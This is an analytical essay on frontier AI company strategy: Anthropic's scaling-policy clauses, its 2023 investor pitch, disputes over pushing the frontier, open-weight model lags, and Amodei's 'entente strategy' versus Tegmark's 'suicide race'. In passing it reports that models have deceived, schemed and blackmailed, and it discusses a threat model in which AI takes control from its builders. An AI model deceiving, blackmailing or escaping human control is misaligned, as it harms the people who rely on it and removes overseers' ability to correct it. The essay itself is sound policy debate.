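The argument for lowering safeguards depends on what they protect against. Suppose a rival offers everyone a model that gives detailed help with making a biological weapon. If Anthropic's equally capable model refuses to help, an attacker can use the rival's, so the refusal prevents little harm. In this case, a second careless developer plausibly adds little risk.

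The argument is much weaker when the danger is that a developer loses control of its own AI. If each careless project has an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, adding a second project raises the total risk from 10 percent to 19 percent. A company might still argue that it should stay at the frontier to do safety research or influence regulation, but it could not claim that its own project adds little risk.

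These clauses could also trigger one another. If one developer cuts its safeguards, a second may cut its own in response, and a third can then cite both to justify doing the same. Stop-and-assist would have the opposite effect, since one developer's caution would give another a reason to stop competing.

OpenAI has promised to stop competing if the leading rival is careful, but it can carry on, perhaps with weaker safeguards, if the rival is careless. These promises don't contradict each other because they apply to different kinds of rival. But under both documents OpenAI judges how careful the rival is, so if it wants to keep going, it has a reason to find fault with the rival.

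### Objections to Anthropic's rewrite

The sharpest criticism of the 2026 rewrite is that Anthropic broke its word. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company had abandoned many commitments, including one not to move ahead if that would be dangerous. In a companion post, Mowshowitz objected that the new policy requires nothing before a release, and that Anthropic commits to safety only when it is in the lead, "unless they change their minds again". The claim about the lead is too strong, because Anthropic also promises to delay if all its highly capable competitors are careful and it has not matched their care. The worry that Anthropic will change its mind again is harder to answer, given how often it has revised the policy.

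Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends partly on what people thought it had promised. Readers argued about this under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. One reader quoted an earlier essay on such policies, which described a developer delaying its AI "if needed" until safeguards were ready. The reader thought it would be odd to take this to mean "unless other groups are not also delaying". But the same essay warned that careful companies might end up bound by rules that others ignored. Anthropic's footnote supports the people who say it never promised to pause whatever its rivals did, though it is easy to see from the main text why so many readers thought it had.

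*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research center GovAI, took a middle position. It argued that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep, and it welcomed the new public risk reports, though these still rely largely on Anthropic's own account. It also raised the concern that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments.

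The appendix may soon matter in practice. Anthropic counts a model as "highly capable" if it crosses a threshold for automating AI research, and either of two conditions is enough. The first is that models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second is that AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Doubling means making two years of progress in one, so if effective compute normally grew ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold in a year.

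METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models had already crossed this threshold by mid-July, though it agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. On November 10, Anthropic announced in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold, because of "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reported that a day earlier Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold.

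Both statements can be true, but together they make it unclear whether Anthropic "will imminently develop" a highly capable model, which is a condition in the appendix for its duty to delay. Even if Anthropic meets that condition, the duty still depends on clear evidence that no competitor is close, or strong evidence that every competitor at that level is careful. Such evidence is hard to get when companies keep their strongest models private. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called for legislation, which, unlike Anthropic's own policy, could bind careless competitors.

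## What did Anthropic tell investors in 2023, and does it fit its stated aims?

In April 2023, the news site TechCrunch reported on a pitch deck it had obtained for Anthropic's Series C, the company's third main round of fundraising. In the deck, Anthropic told investors that the leading AI companies would soon be impossible to catch. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy five months after the report.

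According to TechCrunch, Anthropic hoped to raise as much as $5 billion over two years. It planned to build a model provisionally named "Claude-Next", ten times as capable as the most powerful AI at the time, and expected this to cost $1 billion over 18 months. Training the model would take on the order of 10^25 calculations. Anthropic wrote that such models "could begin to automate large portions of the economy". It also believed that the companies that trained the best models of 2025/26 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

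That last sentence nearly describes a decisive lead, but one that several companies could share. Anthropic did not name itself as one of those companies, but it was raising money to become one.

### Anthropic's words and TechCrunch's

TechCrunch quoted only a few phrases from the deck, including those about automating the economy and about nobody catching up. It paraphrased the claim of a tenfold improvement, which is hard to interpret because capability has no standard unit. Anthropic might have meant ten times the compute, or something much less precise.

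TechCrunch was probably wrong to describe 10^25 operations as several orders of magnitude (at least a hundred times) more than the largest existing models had needed. OpenAI had released GPT-4 three weeks earlier, and Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* puts that model at about 2 × 10^25 operations. If so, Claude-Next would have used about half as much compute as a model already on sale. OpenAI had kept GPT-4's compute secret, so the reporters could not have checked.

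The mistake makes Anthropic's plan look more aggressive than it was. TechCrunch's comparison implies that Anthropic was preparing to far surpass every other developer, but Epoch AI's estimate suggests it was trying to match OpenAI, at least in compute. Anthropic never released a model called Claude-Next, but it released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, within the 18 months. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* estimates that this model took 1.6 × 10^25 operations to train, similar to GPT-4. The estimate is rough because Epoch AI inferred it from the model's test scores.

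### What Anthropic was saying in public

A month before the TechCrunch story, Anthropic had explained its strategy in a public essay, *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The company said that safety research was a major reason for its existence. It argued that this research needed frontier models, because some dangers might appear only in systems close to human level and some safety methods work only on large models.

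Anthropic admitted that this created "a difficult trade-off". Research meant to make AI safer could speed up the release of dangerous technology. But if the most careful developers held back too much, they would be studying systems far behind the frontier, and their work would slow dramatically. Anthropic also warned that rapid progress might set off races in which companies or countries deployed AI they could not trust.

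Anthropic said that it generally did not publish its work on making models more capable, because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". As an example, it said that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It had since begun to deploy Claude, now that the gap between Claude and the best public systems was smaller. Without the delay, Anthropic could probably have released a chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

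The essay and the deck both say that Anthropic had to be at or near the frontier, but they are harder to reconcile on what it would do there. A company can train a very capable model for research and keep it private, as Anthropic did in 2022, but it can't repay billions of dollars that way. Investors who read about automating large parts of the economy would have expected Anthropic to sell the model that did it. And if Anthropic feared a race, telling investors that it would be too late to catch up after 2026 was likely to encourage one, especially once the deck leaked and competitors could read it.

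Anthropic also left out of its essay the forecast that a few companies might pull permanently ahead of everyone else within three years, though that forecast matters at least as much to the public as to investors. It did tell the public that AI might transform the economy within a decade and could speed up AI research.

### Did Anthropic promise not to push the frontier?

Some people believed that Anthropic had ruled out taking the lead. According to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Amodei gave Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early investor in Anthropic, the impression that the company had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch".

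The writer Gwern Branwen formed a similar understanding from a long conversation with Amodei in October 2022. As Branwen recalled it, Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but give the public access only to "second-best models" and wait for someone else to move first, so that it could keep up without adding to the race. This account also matches what Anthropic later wrote about holding back the first Claude.

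The dispute became heated in March 2024, when Anthropic launched Claude 3 and announced that the models set "new industry benchmarks". LessWrong readers asked how this fit with a promise to stay behind. An Anthropic researcher replied that the strategy had never seemed so definite. Before joining, the researcher had understood it as thinking carefully about releases and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety, which did not rule out advancing the state of the art. Another participant, who had been very involved in the community since before Anthropic was founded, had hardly heard of the supposed promise before Claude 3.

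Nobody has produced a written commitment by Anthropic to stay behind the frontier. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, which is critical of Anthropic, describes this as the company's "vibe" around 2022 but acknowledges that it was "not a hard public commitment". In March 2023, Anthropic wrote that it wanted to avoid speeding up AI progress and described one release it had delayed. Still, Moskovitz and Branwen had each spoken to Amodei and reached much the same conclusion, so they probably didn't both imagine it. Most likely, Amodei described an intention that they took to be a policy. Anthropic could have corrected that impression, and benefited while it lasted from the goodwill of people who worried about a race.

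It is doubtful that Claude 3 itself pushed the frontier. Except on a test of graduate-level science questions, it did not do much better than GPT-4, and on some comparisons it did worse than an updated version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had already released. The case that later Claude models pushed the frontier is stronger. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarizes a critic's charge that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors, staff and others the impression that the company would not push the frontier, then released a series of models that did.

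The deck makes the dispute more serious. If Amodei was telling some people that Anthropic would never get meaningfully ahead, while the company was telling investors that the leaders would soon be too far ahead to catch, at least one of those audiences was getting the wrong impression.

Branwen suggested a way for both to be true. Two companies might lead the market, each holding improvements in reserve. If a newcomer spent $10 billion to challenge them, they could cut prices or release a better model, and the newcomer would go bankrupt. Branwen compared this to Intel and AMD, which long dominated the market for computer processors. Anthropic could then be impossible to catch even if it never sold the best model. Critics found it hard to believe that investors would put billions into a company that had agreed never to outdo its main rival. They also pointed out that "anyone" would normally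 include OpenAI.

A simpler explanation is that Anthropic may have meant to stay slightly behind in 2022 and changed its mind when the market took off. Branwen's conversation took place a month before ChatGPT came out, and the deck was in use a few months after. If so, each statement matched what Anthropic believed at the time, but it didn't tell the people relying on the earlier one that its plans had changed.

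### Sales talk, forecast or strategy?

The sentence about nobody catching up appeared in a document meant to raise money, and startups tend to exaggerate in such documents. Anthropic needed to give investors a reason to invest immediately, and a shrinking opportunity is a very good one. OpenAI makes similar arguments. Tae Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* describes a 2026 memo to investors in which OpenAI estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025, compared with OpenAI's 1.9. OpenAI called its own growth "materially ahead and widening".

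Anthropic is accountable for the sentence even if it was sales talk. Either Anthropic believed what it told investors, and the public should take it seriously, or it misled people who were about to give it hundreds of millions of dollars. Some LessWrong readers thought misleading investors would be a grave matter for a company that asks for the public's trust, while others thought it normal for a startup.

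There are good reasons to think Anthropic believed the forecast. Its public essay contains most of the premises. Anthropic wrote that the compute behind the largest models had been growing tenfold a year, and that AI models for writing code were already making AI researchers more productive. If each generation costs several times as much as the last, only companies with large revenues from the current generation can pay for the next. If the current generation also does part of the research, those companies will also make faster progress.

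The forecast would also have made Anthropic's public argument more urgent. If safety research has to happen at the frontier, and nobody can join the frontier after 2026, then a careful company that isn't there by then can never do that research. This gives even a company that dislikes racing a reason to race. OpenAI's founders reasoned similarly when they started a competitor because they feared a single winner.

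The deck is weaker evidence of a strategy for dominance. Anthropic clearly meant to be among the leaders, since the forecast gave investors a reason to fund it only if it was one of them. But it wrote about "companies" in the plural, and nothing TechCrunch quoted was about stopping or restraining anyone. The followers would fall behind because they could not afford to keep up. That falls short of a pivotal act, which would have to stop them, because a company that cannot catch the leader could still build something dangerous a year later.

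Anthropic therefore most likely believed its forecast, worded it in the way most useful for raising money, and intended to be one of the companies that got ahead.

Anthropic's tone was different when it filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's public benefit purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its own technology. Mills (2026) described the warnings in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* as among the most extreme in the history of such filings.

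Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that the company was nevertheless playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. In his reading, Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and the company says it will lose to its rivals without it.

In 2023 Anthropic told investors that the leading AI companies would pull away from the rest, and in 2026 it told them that it might not be one of those leaders. The change of tone doesn't prove that Anthropic changed its mind, because a pitch deck is meant to make investors hopeful, while a registration statement lists what could go wrong, partly to protect the company from lawsuits. Anthropic still seems to believe that some companies will pull away from the others, and it now explicitly gives AI research done by AI as the reason.

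### Amodei's later account of leading

Amodei returned to the question of leading in the November 2026 essay that called for legislation to pace AI development. He denied that the race to the top is about "rushing to build safe AI" before someone else finishes building unsafe AI. The idea is that a company proves by its own conduct that responsible practices are possible, and something like market forces then spreads them.

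Amodei's main example is hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. This mechanism is plausible for practices that are easy to copy, such as publishing a safety policy, but less so for expensive ones, because a competitor that delays its best model for several months loses more in sales than it gains in recruits.

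Amodei conceded that the race to the top involves "a real tension". It works better for the leading company, which has more influence over the others, but "being ahead also accelerates the field". He added that it still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. The race to the top therefore can't by itself justify being first. Anthropic would have to show that the extra influence it gains from leading is worth the extra speed it adds to the field, and Amodei gives no way to measure either.

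He also wrote that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Anthropic's delays in releasing the first Claude in 2022 and Mythos in 2026 support this. It's still unclear whether Anthropic gave up much overall, since it went from having no product in 2022 to first place in the industry in 2026.

In March 2023 Anthropic said it did not wish to speed up AI progress. By November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that it had done so and defended this as necessary to gain influence. The older position would be hard to reconcile with leading the field. Amodei presents the two positions as one strategy that Anthropic has followed imperfectly for six years.

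### Has anyone pulled out of reach?

By December 2026 most of the best models of 2025/26 have appeared, so part of the forecast can be checked. Anthropic became one of the leaders. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) ranked it first in June, ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and credited its early focus on business customers. But Axios also thought the lead "could be fleeting", because Google was raising $80 billion for its own AI. It thought one company was unlikely to take the whole market.

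The lead was under pressure within months. Mowshowitz wrote in October that Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter, when users disliked several of Anthropic's new models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45 percent that quarter. The leading companies can evidently overtake one another, and one contender, xAI, launched only after the deck leaked.

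Followers also remain, and the best evidence of this comes from downloadable, or open-weight, models. Many of the strongest are Chinese, including Moonshot's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted the days these models took to match scores closed models had already reached. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete and a general capability index from Epoch AI. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covered only hacking and computer security.

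| Measure | Open-weight model or group | How far behind the best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores, December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China | 93 days |
| Test scores, December 2026 (Raschka) | Ergo, from Amazon | 177 days |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | Open-weight models generally | About 4.4 months |
| General capability index (Mozilla, from Epoch AI) | Open-weight models generally | About 4 months on average |
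| Computer security (Barry) | GLM-5.3, from China | 6 to 7 months |

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold each year. At that rate, a developer four months behind the leader has a little under half the leader's effective compute, which is a real disadvantage, but it can still compete.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic tasks that brought Anthropic more than $65 billion in annualized revenue. But in their view, nobody had used DeepSeek's R1, the Chinese model that caused a stir in January 2025, for work of real economic value. They also describe a fear among investors that is almost the reverse of the deck's forecast. If open models stay good enough at a fraction of the price, AI models could become a commodity and the leaders' profits would shrink.

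The lags in the table probably understate the true gap, because they compare released models and the leading companies keep stronger ones to themselves. Followers may also be close partly because of distillation, which can keep a company within a few months of the leaders for years without letting it overtake them.

The need for capital has shut out newcomers more effectively than technology has. In 2023 Anthropic thought $1 billion over 18 months would pay for a frontier model. By October 2026, according to Mowshowitz, it had raised $141 billion and committed to spending roughly $800 billion on compute. Very few new companies could raise even $141 billion. The deck was right in the limited sense that starting a frontier developer from nothing in 2027 will be far harder than it was for Anthropic.

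But the forecast was about the cycles after 2026, so it could still come true. If AI takes over most AI research, a follower might stay four months behind while the gap in ability grows, as in the example of developers A and B. So far, the gap has been shrinking. Mozilla found that the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. Closed models can now handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. If both rates continued, which is a big assumption, open models would catch up in about eleven months.

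## What is the "entente strategy" in Anthropic's 2024 essay?

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed what he called an "entente strategy", in which a group of democracies would get ahead in AI, use the lead to win over most of the world, and leave the remaining rivals better off accepting its terms than resisting. OpenAI's Charter and Anthropic's safety policy both leave open what a careful leader should do about developers who refuse to cooperate. Amodei answered a version of that question in which the rivals are countries.

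Amodei published the essay on his own website. Most of it is about the good AI could do, such as curing diseases and reducing poverty, and only a few paragraphs are about the strategy. The strategy concerns what he calls "powerful AI", which would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, could work alone for weeks, and would run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He sums this up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

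### From a temporary lead to an "eternal 1991"

Amodei expects AI to improve human health almost by its nature, but he sees "no strong reason" to expect the same for democracy and peace. AI can help both sides in a conflict, and it may help autocrats more because it makes propaganda and surveillance more effective. He concludes that democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, both to keep autocracies from overpowering them and to prevent human rights abuses inside autocracies.

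The coalition's members would be democracies, though Amodei doesn't name any. They would secure their AI supply chain, scale up their systems quickly, and block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. This should give them a "clear advantage", even if only a temporary one.

The coalition would then use AI to gain "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick. The carrot is a share in the benefits of powerful AI, which the coalition would offer to a wider and wider group of countries in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1953 program in which President Eisenhower offered other countries help with civilian nuclear technology if they gave up military uses. The comparison is loose, since Atoms for Peace did not ask those countries to support a political program.

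As more countries accept, the coalition's worst adversaries become isolated. Eventually they would do better to take the same bargain and "give up competing with democracies", because they would get the benefits and avoid fighting "a superior foe". If this works, the coalition never has to attack anyone, though the offer is persuasive partly because the adversaries would lose a war.

Amodei hopes democracies could turn their superiority into "a durable advantage" and bring about an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's idea that liberal democracy had triumphed for good seemed plausible to many people then. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*, which admires the essay, describes this outcome as perhaps securing the "long-term hegemony of Western democracies".

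Amodei also hopes that autocracies would change from within. Democratic governments could use their better AI to provide information and AI services that autocrats cannot block. As an example, he imagines everyone carrying a superhuman AI version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped bring down the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević. He thinks democracies probably wouldn't need to spread propaganda, but an autocrat would see little difference between propaganda and an AI that can teach his citizens how to overthrow him.

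Amodei calls the strategy his "current guess" and considers the triumph of liberal democracy "perhaps not even likely". Success would take close cooperation between AI companies and governments, and "extraordinarily wise decisions" about balancing the carrot and the stick.

Amodei explains least about how a temporary lead would become a lasting one. In a footnote, he predicts that AI will probably help build better AI, but that the effect will be smaller than people might imagine, so he isn't counting on the lead to grow by itself. The coalition would have to get its adversaries to accept the bargain before they caught up.

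### The paper from RAND

In another footnote, Amodei wrote that the name "entente strategy" came from the title of a forthcoming RAND paper that set out roughly the same strategy. RAND is a research organization in California that does much of its work for the US government. It does not appear to have published a paper under that title.

The closest published proposal to Amodei's is *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024), a Hoover Institution paper that came out two months after his essay. Its four authors include Jason Matheny, RAND's president, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Like Amodei, they want to secure "democratic advantage" in frontier AI through a coalition, but their coalition is mainly defensive. It would find out what hostile governments and terrorists could do with the most advanced AI, and prepare countermeasures. They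 call this a "base camp" and leave open whether governments should push on to the "summit" of AGI.

Zelikow and colleagues propose three circles of cooperation. The smallest, built around the British and American AI safety institutes, would do the secret defense work. The second would bring together the countries that supply AI hardware. Outside China, six countries dominate that supply: the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel. The widest circle would share scientific findings with everyone. If China set up a safety institute, Zelikow and colleagues would welcome it into the second circle.

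They also discuss, without endorsing it, an AI equivalent of Atoms for Peace, in which countries that received the benefits of safe AI would accept safeguards on their own AI work. An autocracy could agree to that much more easily than to promoting democracy. If the unpublished RAND paper resembled this one, Amodei's version was considerably more ambitious.

RAND's later publications take different positions. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whoever is ahead. They state that this is not a strategy for winning the race.

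### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist whose research group works on AI safety, replied the same month in *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024). He called the entente a delusion and argued that it would harm the United States' own interests.

He first argues that if the West tries to win a race to AGI, China is virtually certain to race too, and both sides will then cut corners on safety.

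Tegmark argues that someone will probably build AGI before anyone knows how to control it. Just as engineers built airplanes before they could build a mechanical bird, he says, they are learning to build thinking machines without understanding how minds work. He says most alignment research trains models not to *say* bad things rather than not to *want* them, which he compares to teaching a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also expects the first AGI to combine a language model with memory, databases and other tools, and considers research on controlling such hybrids extremely primitive.

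Tegmark challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling such a system. He argues that a company with a good plan would share it with competitors, because if the company lost the race, it would want the winner to use the plan.

From these premises he concludes that the contest is a "suicide race". The winner of an ordinary arms race is at least better off than its rival, but he argues that both sides lose this one as soon as either reaches the finish line, because the winner's AI takes control from the winner too. He predicts an "eternal 1984" with a non-human Big Brother instead of an eternal 1991.

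Amodei gave his fullest answer in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He agreed that a country of AI geniuses would have a good chance of taking over the world if it chose to, but denied that this choice is inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles". In his view, the pessimists assume that an AI will pursue a single goal by any means, while real models pick up a wide range of humanlike personalities from their training text. He added that people who don't build AI systems underestimate how often neat theories about those systems turn out to be wrong.

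This is a fair reply to anyone who claims that disaster is certain, but Tegmark's argument requires only a substantial risk of disaster. If AI behavior is as hard to predict as Amodei says, nobody can be confident of a good outcome either. Amodei calls training "more an art than a science" and reports that models have deceived, schemed and blackmailed.

His other answer is that holding back wouldn't help. He wrote that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and that nobody can enforce an agreement. Tegmark later described this thinking as typical of a camp that wants to "race to superintelligence safely" because it considers superintelligence inevitable. The description fits Amodei, who thinks powerful AI was probably inevitable once humanity invented the transistor.

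The disagreement is easier to see with some invented numbers. Suppose the outcome is worth 100 points if the coalition builds powerful AI and keeps control of it, 80 if nobody builds it, 10 if a rival builds it and keeps control, and 0 if anyone builds it and loses control. Assume also that the coalition always finishes first if it races, and that if it holds back, the rival may or may not build powerful AI.

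| Chance that whoever builds it keeps control | Chance that the rival builds it if the coalition holds back | Expected points if the coalition races | Expected points if it holds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 20 | 41 |
| 20% | 100% | 20 | 2 |
| 90% | 50% | 90 | 44.5 |

In the first two rows, the builder will probably lose control, as Tegmark fears. Even then, holding back is the better choice only if there is a good chance the rival will too. Tegmark's argument therefore requires both of his claims, that control is unlikely and that China can be expected to stop.

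Tegmark does argue for the second. Countries regulate drugs and airplanes out of self-interest, and he thinks the United States and China would each restrict uncontrollable AI for the same reason. Both could go "full steam ahead" with what he calls tool AI, which people can control and use for specific goals. AGI would have to wait until its makers could quantify the risk, as the makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors must. The two countries would then have a reason to jointly "strong-arm" others into adopting the same standards. Like Amodei's plan, Tegmark's ends with a powerful coalition pressuring everyone else, but China would help lead it.

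Amodei's alternative is to improve the odds of keeping control. Denying chips to autocracies would slow them for a few years, and democracies could "spend" that buffer on building AI more carefully. In the first row of the table, if the extra time raised the coalition's chance of keeping control from 20 to 50 percent, going ahead would be worth 50 points, while holding back would still be worth 41.

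The coalition would still have to use the buffer for safety work, and its own companies are racing one another. Amodei wants a common legal framework to address that race, but he wrote in January that American policymakers had largely rejected even the modest rules Anthropic proposed. He also admits a "genuine tension" between taking time to make AI safe and staying ahead of authoritarian countries.

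### Would a threatened rival wait?

RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) uses the prisoner's dilemma to introduce the contest between the United States and China. In that game, each side does better by competing, whatever the other does, although both would gain from cooperating. In a suicide race, however, nobody gains from being the only one to compete. An agreement should therefore be easier to reach if both governments share Tegmark's view of the danger. If only one of them does, the other still has a strong reason to compete.

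Another problem with the entente strategy is that the coalition makes its final offer to its adversaries once it has military superiority. A government that sees this coming has the most reason to act before then, while it still can. It might spend more on its own AI, steal the coalition's models, or attack its data centers.

Schmidt, who co-wrote the Hoover paper on democratic advantage, also proposed a doctrine of "mutual assured AI malfunction" with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Defense, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Unleash A New Cold War*. Under this doctrine, which is modeled on nuclear deterrence, a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project if the rival seemed about to gain dominance. If China adopted it, sabotage might prevent the coalition from ever making its offer.

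Amodei's own doubts about nuclear deterrence make the danger worse. He thinks a country with powerful AI might use it to find the other side's nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or disable the satellites that detect launches. He was describing a threat to democracies, but Chinese leaders can apply the same reasoning to a coalition that openly seeks military superiority. The essay also favors helping democracies' intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside".

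A defender of the strategy can reply that China would race anyway, since powerful AI is so valuable, and that it won't make much progress without enough chips. This answers the worry about racing better than the worry about sabotage, because China needs far fewer chips to damage a data center than to match the coalition's AI.

### Who counts as a democracy, and who restrains the coalition?

In 2024 Amodei gave no test for membership in the entente. *Machines of Loving Grace* divides the world into democracies and autocracies. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this is the wrong division, because authoritarianism describes how a country treats its own people. To decide whether a country's weapons threaten others, it argues, one should ask whether the country is aggressive. It also points out that Amodei himself thinks the Chinese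 people are the most likely victims of their government's AI.

Autocrats have always depended on human enforcers, who sometimes refuse orders, and Anthropic warns that powerful AI may end that dependence. Amodei thinks repression could then become nearly impossible to end, even if no country conquered another. He also worries that recursive self-improvement could give the leader in AI a "runaway advantage", so he has a reason to fear an autocracy that isn't aggressive yet. This worry is a change from 2024, when he played down how much AI would speed up its own development.

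But if the problem is repression inside China, the coalition's purpose is partly to change how China is governed. Amodei wrote in January that people may come to find autocracy unacceptable once powerful AI exists. The Chinese Communist Party could reasonably take that as a threat to its survival, whatever the coalition promised about China's borders.

The coalition could also be dangerous to its own citizens. Amodei ranked democracies with advanced AI as his second-greatest worry, after the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of other autocracies and AI companies. Democracies normally rely on soldiers and officials being able to refuse to turn on the public, but AI could weaken that safeguard because it takes few people to operate. He compared democracies armed with AI to an immune system, which the body needs but which can also attack it.

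His rule is that democracies may defend themselves with AI in any way that would not make them "more like our autocratic adversaries". He applies it to four uses of AI:

- Domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda are "entirely illegitimate".
- Fully autonomous weapons and AI for strategic decisions have legitimate uses in defending democracy, so he would allow them with safeguards. His main fear is too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

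He also wants an international taboo on the worst abuses of AI. In some cases, he would treat large-scale AI surveillance, AI propaganda and certain offensive uses of autonomous weapons as crimes against humanity.

The main difficulty is enforcement. Amodei notes, without naming countries, that safeguards against abuse are already eroding in some democracies. If the United States were one of them, its partners could hardly expel it, because it has most of the leading AI companies. According to The Decoder, critics who question whether Anthropic is keeping its distance from such abuses point to its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, a data company that helps US immigration authorities track migrants.

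### The coalition in 2026

Amodei set out the coalition in more detail in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He argued that AI would reset geopolitics at least as much as nuclear weapons did, and suggested that a country three years behind in AI might be like medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines.

Members of the coalition would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries. They would make their safety rules for companies compatible. They would also work together to spread AI's benefits faster, for example by harmonizing drug approvals. They would defend one another with AI-powered drones, cyberdefenses and shared intelligence, and help one another through any economic crisis that AI caused.

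To join this time, countries would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties. Amodei's recommended safeguards include a ban on domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and a right for anyone facing government action to get advice from an AI model at least as capable as the government's own. The coalition would start with democracies and gradually admit countries that are "less naturally aligned" but willing to meet its standards. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, and ideally the whole world would join.

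This partly answers the objection about regime types, because countries would qualify partly by how they use AI. The offer is also milder than in 2024. Amodei no longer asks countries to support a strategy to promote democracy, and the main penalty for staying out is losing access to chips and other benefits. But he still wants democracies to be able to "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes, and he proposes safeguards that mostly protect people from their own governments, with much less to protect outsiders from the coalition.

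Jordan Ryan of the Toda Peace Institute, a research institute in Tokyo, criticized the plan from the perspective of countries outside the coalition. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, Ryan (2026) praised Amodei for asking governments to regulate his own industry but argued that a closed group of states cannot manage risks that reach everyone. For example, a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whether or not their government had joined. Ryan also argued that safety rules need inspectors where the dangerous work happens, which may be outside the coalition, and the consent of countries that helped write them.

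Ryan thinks Amodei has taken the wrong lesson from nuclear weapons. Besides alliances, the nuclear age produced the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which were meant for rivals as well as friends. He also objects that developing countries appear in Amodei's plan only as recipients of benefits, though many have weak health systems and poor cyberdefenses and would be among the first to suffer. He wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verification before the next big leap in AI, and he wants the most dangerous systems to be certified by a body with broader legitimacy than any coalition.

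Zelikow and colleagues had already given the best reply to this in 2024. They think universal controls on dangerous technology have a bad record, particularly those on biological and chemical weapons. Even the United States and the Soviet Union took eighteen years to reach their first nuclear arms control agreement, and did so only after the worst of their confrontation had passed. Amodei thinks powerful AI could arrive much faster than that, in a year or two. Ryan acknowledges part of the problem, citing the 2001 collapse of talks on inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, but he sees it as a reason to start early.

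Ryan's case is strongest on biological weapons. The best Chinese models are only months behind the leading American ones, and many of these Chinese models can be downloaded by anyone. A coalition without China could test every model its own members build, but it could not control which models a terrorist downloads. Amodei seemed to recognize this in January. He wrote that he was generally skeptical of international cooperation on AI, but that biological weapons might be an exception because "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks". In June he listed biological risk among the problems for the coalition's members to coordinate on.

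## Why does Anthropic argue for chip export controls, and how large a lead does it want?

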